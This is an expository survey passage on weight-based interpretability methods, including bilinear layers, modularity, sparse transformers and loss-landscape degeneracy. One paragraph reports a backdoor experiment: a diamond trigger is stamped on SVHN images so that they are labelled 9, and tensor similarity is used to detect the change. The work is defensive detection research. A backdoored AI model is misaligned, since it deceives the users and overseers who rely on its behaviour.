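Sharkey presents the whole layer as a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices, B_ijk = W_ij V_ik. Combining it with an output direction gives an interaction matrix. For a layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 2,048 neurons, the tensor has about 453 million entries and the three weight matrices have 4.7 million in total, so in practice one works with the matrices. The tensor is useful when there are no output directions to start from. Pearce and colleagues flatten its two input indices into one and apply SVD, which finds the output directions with the largest weights. In a digit classifier, the first of these directions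 roughly separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a strong vertical line, from 5, which has a strong horizontal one.

The note also extends the transformer framework of Elhage and colleagues, which left out MLPs, to include bilinear ones. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP's input is the token's own vector plus the output of each attention head, and a bilinear layer multiplies these contributions in pairs. With 12 heads, there are 13 contributions and 169 ordered pairs. Each pair has its own fixed tensor, though the attention patterns still depend on the text.

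### Image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each network had an embedding matrix, one bilinear layer and an output matrix with a row for each class. They used those rows as output directions and mapped the eigenvectors back to pixels to view them as images.

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors mostly matched evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors detected edges, including the gap between trouser legs. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, so the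 network's computation on real digits is effectively low-rank. The top eigenvectors also had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 across networks trained from different random starts, so they do not depend on a particular training run.

Regularisation, meaning measures taken in training to discourage overfitting, made a large difference. Without it, eigenvectors picked out odd pixels near the edge of the image. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these and gave more digit-like patterns. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that more noise also lowers the rank, but measurements in their appendix show that it increases the number of important eigenvectors. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, reduced that number without changing the eigenvectors much.

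Another test used a puzzle with a known answer, from a challenge set by Stephen Casper. The label is "true" if a digit image closely resembles a certain picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. A bilinear network trained on the task had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the hidden picture. This is a success at recovering an algorithm from weights, but the task suits the method unusually well because the square of a dot product is large for both a pattern and its negative. The method also did not work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

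Adversarial patterns, which are changes to an input that make a network misclassify it, can test whether the eigenvectors causally affect its output. Pearce and colleagues built theirs from the weights alone. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image might also activate overlapping eigenvectors for other digits, so they looked for a pattern with a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a set of leading eigenvectors. For example, if the chosen eigenvector is (1, 0) and another is (0.6, 0.8), the pattern is (1, −0.75). The resulting patterns did not look like a 3, but they lowered accuracy much more than the same pixels in shuffled order and made the classifier more likely to answer 3. For a network trained without noise, the researchers made a pattern that changed only border pixels, which are active in fewer than 1% of images. This pattern also caused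 misclassifications, which confirms that the artefacts visible in the eigenvectors were weaknesses of the network.

The same algebra works for convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at every position in an image. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) fixes a direction among the output channels and obtains "eigenfilters". At each position, each eigenfilter adds its eigenvalue times its squared response to the output in that direction.

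### Language models and the dependence on SAE features

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output. Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer transformer with about 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions pair features for negation with features that promote negative words, and either kind alone has little effect. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Much as in the x₁x₂ example, a sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors and their contributions cancel, but adding negation makes the positive contribution larger. Activations computed from the two eigenvectors correlated at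 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where it was active.

The broader test covered this model and two others, with 162 and 335 million weights, trained on web text. On inputs where a feature was active, the average correlation between its activation and a one-eigenvector approximation was around 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. Two eigenvectors per feature is a very compact description of a layer with thousands of neurons, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only a little over half the variance in a feature's strength.

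The figures also depend heavily on the autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and measured the average correlation for two eigenvectors.

| Relative SAE training time | Reconstruction error | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
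| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The layer's weights were identical in all five cases, so an SAE that scores almost as well as a better-trained one on the usual measure can still make the layer seem far more complicated. Low rank here therefore describes the weights together with a set of features learned from data. Pearce and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from a hidden transition late in SAE training.

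### Stacking layers

A second bilinear layer multiplies two quadratics and gives a polynomial of degree four. In general, L layers give degree 2^L. If each layer also receives a constant input, the polynomial can include terms of every lower degree. One can still write the whole network as a single tensor, but it soon becomes impractically large. With 256 inputs and three layers of width 256, the tensor for one output has 257⁸ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) entries, while the layers themselves contain only about 400,000 weights.

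Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way to analyse this tensor without building it. They call their stacked bilinear networks χ-nets. Starting at the input, their algorithm makes each layer's weights orthonormal and moves the remainder into the next layer, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Then, for each hidden space, it computes a matrix that measures how much of the whole network's tensor passes through each direction, and takes its eigenvectors. Finally, it deletes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. The resulting error in the overall tensor has a known upper bound, but there is no such bound yet for the error in the network's loss.

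The method was tested on a three-layer network that classifies SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with about 85% accuracy. It could discard some 70% of the hidden dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and 90% with a small loss. The effective number of dimensions in the four hidden spaces was 2.1, 3.3, 13.3 and 5.7, compared with 83.4, 165.9, 100.5 and 229.2 when SVD was applied to one layer at a time. This is good evidence that a matrix can look complicated in isolation even when the rest of the network uses little of its output.

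About 90% of the weight norm in the first two layers of the simplified network came from interactions with the constant input, which are linear. Because these layers were nearly linear, Dooms and colleagues could treat them as plain matrices and trace the last layer's leading eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels, where the results resembled digits. The researchers expect interactions across layers to be harder to interpret in deeper models, and they list using data in the decomposition as future work.

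### Attention and whole-network comparisons

Standard attention is not polynomial, because it exponentiates its scores and divides the results by their sum. A polynomial version multiplies two sets of raw attention scores entry by entry. Each score has degree two in the token vectors, so the product of two scores has degree four, and multiplying by the values raises the layer's degree to five. Degrees multiply across layers, so a bilinear attention layer followed by a bilinear MLP has degree 10, and 12 such blocks have degree 10¹². Expanding such a polynomial term by term is infeasible. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) reports that researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, encountered this exponential growth in 2022 when they tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different degree.

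Some questions about the whole polynomial can be answered without expanding it. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compute the cosine similarity between two networks' tensors layer by layer. They first symmetrise the tensors, much as we averaged Q above, so two networks that compute the same function up to a positive scale factor score exactly 1, even if their weights differ. The score also equals the agreement between the two networks' outputs, averaged over random Gaussian inputs.

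They tested it on a one-layer SVHN classifier with a backdoor. Partway through training, they began stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9. The network learned to classify stamped images as 9 96% of the time, and its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated copies of the network saved before the change from those saved after it, with higher numbers meaning clearer separation.

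| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

The last measure works best but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity doesn't require the trigger, but it needs copies of the model from before the backdoor for comparison. It also counts differences on random noise that may never matter for photographs. In a two-layer attention-only language model, it showed distinct stages of training that the other measures blurred. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components responsible. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), a more abstract paper by some of the same researchers,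 treats interpretation as a search for simpler parts that leave the model's function unchanged.

All of this requires every part of the network to be polynomial. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes TensorLens, which writes an ordinary transformer as one fourth-order tensor, but the tensor is different for each input. *Reading Why* (2026) uses a polynomial text classifier and ranks words by integrated gradients, which divide a score among the inputs by adding up its sensitivity to each one along a path from a neutral input. In a polynomial model, the shares can be computed exactly and sum to the score. Replacing only the bilinear MLP with a GELU one lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.0% to 77.1%, but the shares no longer added up exactly. The top-ranked word changed the answer in 27% of test pairs instead of 45%, and agreement with human annotators fell from 0.53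 to 0.46.

### What bilinear layers cost

Many open language models use SwiGLU, which computes Swish(Wx) ⊙ (Vx) and so differs from a bilinear layer only by the Swish function applied to one factor. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared models that had equal numbers of weights and differed only in their MLPs. The final losses (log-perplexity, lower is better) were 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for bilinear and 1.636 for SwiGLU, so bilinear layers beat the older standard, ReLU, and did slightly worse than SwiGLU. In an earlier convolutional language model, however, the bilinear version did much worse than the gated one. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) found in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* that a sigmoid gate lowered perplexity by about 20 points from the bilinear model's 61, or roughly 0.4 in log-perplexity.

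Pearce and colleagues measured losses on children's stories of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6% less training to reach the bilinear model's loss, but its steps were slower, and the gap in loss shrank to 0.001 when both had equal training time. Dooms and colleagues describe χ-nets as matching the accuracy of ReLU networks on SVHN, but in their own comparison the ReLU networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate at every depth.

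Replacing attention as well hurts performance more. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million weights on web text and found that the fully polynomial one needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Nearly all of this extra data was due to replacing attention, since bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about the same. The comparison assumes equal speed per step, and the polynomial model had around 10% more weights and kept a small non-polynomial normalisation. Allowing for such problems, Riggs estimated that the true figure could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than standard attention. Smaller models did much worse, possibly because Riggs used settings tuned for standard attention. None of these experiments used a model close to frontier size, so the effect at that scale is unknown.

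A trained model can also be converted to use bilinear layers. The Swish function is z · sigmoid(βz), and with β = 0 it becomes z/2, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and then continued training, using 400 million tokens in all. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than for a copy trained on the same text without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. They tried only one schedule for lowering β. Conversion also changes the model's weights, so its mechanisms may not match the original's.

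In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) calculate the polynomial that best approximates an MLP or gated layer, assuming Gaussian inputs, without changing the network. For one ReLU neuron whose input z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best quadratic is about 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z², which explains 97% of the variance. The fit is poor for unusual inputs. At z = −5, for example, the ReLU gives 0 and the quadratic gives about 2.7. On artificial data with the same means and covariances as the real MNIST digits, quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST.

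Even the linear approximation captured input directions that the original ReLU network used. Belrose and Rigg found these directions by applying SVD to the approximation's coefficients, then removed them from the test images. Removing the top four brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, though people could still read the digits.

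## Modules and subnetworks found in the weights

Singular vectors and eigenvectors usually combine many neurons. Researchers who study modularity keep the neurons and weights as they are and look for groups among them. Some train networks with so few nonzero weights that a person can follow the connections.

### Clusters in the weight graph

A neural network can be treated as a graph in which each neuron is a node and edges join neurons in adjacent layers. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between its two neurons. A good division into clusters has strong edges within clusters and weak edges between them. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well a division does this. It is calculated by dividing the total strength of the edges leaving each cluster by the cluster's volume, which is the sum of all the edge strengths at its neurons, and then adding up these ratios.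 A lower n-cut means a better division.

Suppose a network has inputs a and b and outputs c = 4a + b and d = a + 4b. Every neuron has one edge of strength 4 and one of strength 1. The clusters {a, c} and {b, d} each have a volume of 10, and the edges between them have a total strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. The clusters {a, d} and {b, c} give 1.6, and separating a from the rest gives 5/5 + 5/15, or about 1.33. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of a cluster's edge strength that goes to other clusters, which is 0.2 for {a, c} and {b, d}.

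A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so researchers approximate the best division by spectral clustering. They compute the eigenvectors of the matrix I − D⁻¹A with the smallest eigenvalues, using one eigenvector for each cluster wanted. Here A contains the edge strengths and D contains the total strength at each neuron. In the example, with the neurons in the order a, b, c, d, the eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Each neuron's entries in these vectors serve as its coordinates, which puts a and c at (1, 1) and b and d at (1, −1). A standard algorithm then groups nearby points into clusters.

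In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues divided image classifiers into 12 clusters each in this way. Any uneven set of weights allows some clustering, so they compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The weights in the four-neuron example, two 4s and two 1s, can be arranged in six ways. The lowest possible n-cut is 0.4 for two of these arrangements and about 1.1 for the other four.

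They also varied the training. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and pruning here deleted 90% of the weights. The table shows averages over five networks for each condition.

| Network and training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
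| Small convolutional network on MNIST, dropout and pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The MLP results are statistically clear, but the clusters are far from separate. Even with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a typical cluster's edge strength goes to neurons outside it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. Six larger networks trained on ImageNet each clustered better than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, sometimes by very little (4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50). Results were similar with four, seven and ten clusters instead of 12, but with two clusters no MLP did significantly better than its shuffled copies.

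Clustering seems to come from learning rather than from the training procedure itself. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on random images with random labels. Networks that could not memorise a large set of these images were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When the researchers made the set small enough to memorise and left out dropout, all ten networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

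The n-cut also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a and b are coordinates of the residual stream, which one can rotate without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives new inputs a′ and b′, with c ≈ 3.5a′ − 2.1b′ and d ≈ 3.5a′ + 2.1b′. The layer computes the same function, but its lowest n-cut rises from 0.4 to about 1.0. Rotating MLP neurons this way would change the function because of the ReLU, but doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the edge weights without changing the function.

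### Whether clusters have functions

Strong connections within a cluster do not show that it has a distinct function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this by switching off a cluster's neurons in one layer and measuring the loss of accuracy. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. For unusually many clusters, the loss was larger than for the random groups. The average loss was also larger for clusters than for random groups in VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but it was smaller in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10.

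Hod and colleagues then optimised an image to activate each cluster as strongly as possible. In most networks, a single image could excite a cluster more than a random group of neurons, which suggests that the cluster's neurons respond to related features. The clusters showed almost no sign of specialising in particular classes, and switching one off often affected the classes more evenly than switching off a random group. Clusters based on the weights did about as well as clusters based on correlated activations. Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to find groups worth closer study, since it does not identify what a group does.

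### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to grouping neurons at all because two computations can pass through the same neuron using different weights. They instead search for a subset of weights that performs a chosen subtask.

The method freezes the trained network and gives each weight a number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to sigmoid(lᵢ), initially 0.9. It samples masks of zeros and ones, runs the masked network on the subtask, and adjusts the lᵢ by gradient descent to minimise the error on the subtask plus a penalty, αΣlᵢ, which favours deleting weights. An on-off choice has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth version. At the end, it keeps every weight whose probability exceeds ½. Fractional masks would be easier to train, but they could rescale the weights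 and so build a new function.

If a mask isolates a module, the weights it keeps should do the subtask and little else, and deleting them from the full network should damage only that subtask. One feedforward network was trained to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. Keeping only the weights in the mask for the first sum gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1%, or chance, on the second. Deleting those weights instead gave 20% on the first and 94% on the second. The network had learned addition twice, so what a person would call one function may correspond to several sets of weights. When a network was trained to either add or multiply the same inputs, depending on an instruction, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs enter and outputs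 leave than on whether the operations are similar.

They also trained networks on all kinds of command, translating "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", for example. They then learned a mask using a subset in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked networks did badly on the combinations missing from that subset, and in one network the mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for "jump". The researchers take this as evidence that the original network used weights specific to particular combinations rather than a general rule.

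In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick looked for subnetworks that handle the parts of a compound task. A network saw four images and had to pick the one that broke a rule, for example that one shape must be inside another and touching it. They learned a mask that selected the weights for "inside" alone. They then tested the network with only those weights, and the full network without them, on cases that depended on "inside" and cases that depended on "touching".

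In ResNet50 and in BERT-Small, a small language model given similar tasks about grammatical agreement, the differences were mostly in the direction modularity predicts. For a rule combining touching with the number of shapes, ResNet50 had a separable subnetwork for touching, but its handling of number was spread across the network. Lepori and colleagues repeated the search in randomly initialised networks. In three cases, one of which was number in that rule, the trained networks' results did not differ significantly from those of the random networks. Pretraining made the language models more consistently modular, but not the image models.

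The random controls matter because training a mask can create a function that the full network never uses. For example, a network that computes y = x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂) always outputs x₁, but a mask that keeps only the middle term gives y = ReLU(x₂), which looks like a module for detecting x₂. The same problem weakens the result for "jump". The penalty favors deleting weights that aren't needed on the training subset, so the mask may extract a shortcut from a network that normally follows a general rule. Deleting the masked weights from the full network is a useful second check, though it is less strict than requiring that parts can be ablated in any combination. Both studies also had to specify the subtasks in advance.

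### Training for sparse weights

One can also train a network to have few connections, instead of searching a dense network for small parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This sparsity makes the axes meaningful even in the residual stream, because rotating them would generally make zero weights nonzero.

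"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the method searches for the smallest circuit that keeps the loss below a target when every neuron or channel outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges (nonzero weights) as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Some of this gap may come from measuring circuits in individual neurons and channels, since a compact mechanism in the dense model would count as large if it lay along other directions.

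The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit's main components are connected to the rest of the network by 41 edges.

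A circuit for closing nested lists was less self-contained. Its six channels have 283 such edges, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The circuit still led to a correct prediction. The model computes nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both this model and dense models of similar ability made that error.

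Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They found that enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, but they had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

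As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps translating between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back into the dense model, the dense model's probability of using the other mark rose sharply. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

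### Describing single weights

With so few weights left, one can try to describe each separately. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. For example, a function might check whether the current token is "import" or "from".

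Each function is scored by deleting the weight everywhere except at the places the function picks out. If deleting the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it at those places reduces the increase to 0.0001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. A function passes if restoring the weight at its places recovers at least 75%, restoring it only at the other places recovers at most 25%, and the function covers no more than half the text.

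According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of weights have such a description. The main results show how much this figure depends on the test. They cover a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and dense pair that Drori trained on simple stories, and a standard dense model, Pythia-70m. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions passed reliably over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Passed on original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
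|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair is the fairest comparison, because the two models have the same architecture and training text. The rates are percentages of nonzero weights, and even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights fail the strictest test. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models stays the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their functions mostly check one token or its immediate neighbours, so they would miss a weight that depends on meaning or longer context.

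### Sparse factors of an existing model

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to get sparse connections without training a new model. They approximate an existing matrix W by a product AB in which most entries of A and B are zero. Column i of A and row i of B form a rank-one piece that reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates, whereas a piece from SVD normally connects to almost every coordinate.

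For a fixed number of nonzero entries, the method chooses factors A and B to minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over activations h recorded from the model. This fits the factors to inputs the model actually receives. A variant uses the weights alone. Finding the best pair of factors is computationally intractable, so the method alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed, repeatedly keeping only the largest entries. To find a circuit, it ranks the pieces by their estimated effect on a task, keeps the top few and fixes the rest at their average activations.

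Yan and colleagues replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion weights. They report that they matched the accuracy of transcoders and other trained replacements with less than 1% of the data, and found circuits with fewer edges. The original form of VPD did not reach the required accuracy, so they used a modified version in the circuit comparison. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once, but had to retrain the nonzero entries to correct the accumulated errors.

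Edge counts favour a method that limits edges directly, and they don't measure whether a person can interpret the pieces. The method also depends on the choice of axes. In a model trained for sparsity, the zeros give the residual stream's coordinates a special status, but GPT-2 and Qwen weren't trained this way. A rotated copy of either model could therefore have different sparse factors and different circuits.

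## Degeneracy and symmetry in the loss landscape

Rotating the residual stream is one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its behaviour. The loss landscape, which is the loss viewed as a function of all the weights, is flat along every such change. Degeneracy is the existence of these flat directions around a trained network. Several methods use the flat directions to identify which weights affect the network's behaviour.

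### Weight settings that compute the same function

If we swap two neurons in an MLP, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer with 3,072 neurons has 3,072! orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits. The same applies to attention heads and to the coordinates inside them. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 equivalent arrangements for two heads of width four. Models that take weights as input need to treat all these arrangements alike.

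Other symmetries are continuous. A ReLU neuron's contribution stays the same if we multiply its incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In an attention head, we can insert any invertible matrix M and its inverse between W_O and W_V without changing the output. For a head with 128 dimensions, M has 16,384 entries, which gives these two matrices 16,384 free directions. The 24 heads of the small transformer that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues studied have about 393,000 together, or 1.4% of the number of weights they decomposed. The query and key matrices have the same freedom, unless the model transforms queries and keys by position before comparing them.

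*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) distinguishes between discrete and continuous symmetries. Reordering attention heads only relabels them, which gives copies of the same network at different points in parameter space. Continuous symmetries create flat directions in the loss at the network's current parameters.

### A flat direction in two weights

Suppose a network with weights a and b computes y = abx, and its task is to return its input. For x = 1, the squared error is L = (ab − 1)². The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves. Its diagonal entries are 2b² and 2a², and its off-diagonal entries are both 4ab − 2. At a = b = 1, all four entries equal 2, so the Hessian has eigenvalue 4 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1).

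Raising both weights by 0.1 gives a loss of 0.0441, while raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.0001. The second loss is so small because the network depends only on the product of its two weights, which barely changes. The zero eigenvalue means that, to second order, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

The loss is zero along the curve ab = 1, and the direction (1, −1) is only tangent to this curve. The straight line in that direction reaches a loss of 1 at (a, b) = (2, 0), while the loss is still 0 at (2, ½), which is on the curve. The Hessian at (2, ½) has eigenvalues 8.5 and 0, so the same function has more than twice the curvature it had before. The curvature therefore depends partly on how the product ab is split between the two weights.

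### Removing the freedom

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that weights with no effect on behaviour obscure the structure of the computation. They propose rewriting a network in a form that is the same for all equivalent weight settings, hoping this will show its mechanisms more clearly. Symmetries built into an architecture are easy to handle, for example by studying the product W_OW_V instead of its two factors. Trained networks should also have degeneracies that depend on their data, which have to be found case by case.

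The training loss is a poor guide to which weight changes preserve a network's function. Two different functions can have the same average loss, and training usually stops before reaching a minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues instead use a "behavioural loss", the mean squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. It is zero at the original weights and stays zero only if every output on the dataset stays the same.

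They identify three sources of flat directions, without claiming that the list is complete:

- Activations may span fewer dimensions than the layer has. If h₁ always equals h₂, then w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ depends only on w₁ + w₂. Every neuron in the next layer has this freedom, so a single dependence of this kind gives 3,072 free directions if the next layer has 3,072 neurons.
- Later layers may ignore some directions. Weights that write only to those directions then have no effect, at least to second order.
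- Nonlinearities may switch together. Two ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs act as a small linear layer, and we can mix them within limits. Attention heads with identical attention patterns can also exchange parts of their value matrices. For two heads of 128 dimensions, this adds 32,768 free directions.

Bushnaq and colleagues show that in ReLU networks, the freedom in the weights created by dependent activations and synchronised neurons can be used to remove connections. In the example with h₁ = h₂, we can replace w₁ with w₁ + w₂ and set w₂ to zero, which disconnects h₂ without changing any output on the dataset. But exact dependences are unlikely in real networks, so in practice one has to accept small changes in behaviour and decide how small they must be. Bushnaq and colleagues call this choice an open problem.

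### Counting effective parameters

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures degeneracy with the learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and 2λ serves as a count of effective parameters. For two weights with loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1 and the count is 2. The local learning coefficient is defined using only the weight settings near one trained solution.

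| Loss near the minimum | Weights | Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues | λ | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (ab − 1)² | 2 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| w₁²w₂², at (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

In the last two rows, the Hessian is zero even though the loss rises. For w₁²w₂², either weight can change freely while the other stays at zero, but changing both raises the loss. The settings with zero loss form a cross, which is why the count is 1.

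*Patterning* (2026) explains that, among solutions with equal loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers the one with the lowest λ. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that such predictions apply directly only at the global minimum of the loss, so they need extending to cover real networks. They also suggest measuring λ at a chosen nonzero ε, so that functions differing only by noise count as the same.

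Researchers now use the coefficient λ to locate structure as well as to measure complexity. In small transformers, changes in λ during training mark distinct stages of learning. Versions of λ restricted to particular weights distinguish the roles of attention heads in models with known mechanisms. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model (which scores other models' answers) with 9 billion. The coefficient can show that a head has become more complex, or that it matters more for one kind of text, but not which directions in the head's weights are responsible.

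### Degeneracy and modules

The cross also explains why Bushnaq and colleagues expect degenerate networks to be modular. If two modules share no variables, a free change inside one can't affect whether a change inside the other is free, so their free directions add up, as they would if the cross were a whole plane. If the modules interact, some combinations of free changes may raise the loss. Other things being equal, separate modules therefore give a lower learning coefficient, which learning favours according to the theory.

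The argument is heuristic, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out gaps in it. It holds the connections between modules fixed, and letting them vary could change the total. There may also be far more non-modular solutions than modular ones.

The argument leads to a new way of scoring modules. The strength of each connection should be divided by √ε, and the logarithms of the results summed across connections through different variables. If ε = 0.0001, then √ε = 0.01, and two independent connections of strength 0.1 restrict the modules about as much as one of strength 1, because (0.1/0.01) × (0.1/0.01) = 1/0.01. The n-cut, which Filan and colleagues used to cluster neurons, would count the pair as only a fifth as strong as the single connection.

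### The local interaction basis

In a companion paper, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned part of this proposal into an algorithm. It changes the axes of the activations in each layer, as follows:

1. Record the layer's activations on a dataset and find their principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which they vary. Drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
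2. Working backwards from the output, compute the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to every remaining direction, on every input.
3. Stack these gradients into one large matrix and apply SVD. Use its read vectors as the new axes, drop those with singular values near zero, and scale the rest by their singular values.
4. Measure how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer, using integrated gradients, and draw the results as a graph.

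The local interaction basis drops a direction that has no effect on the next layer, even if the direction varies so much that ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) would rank it first.

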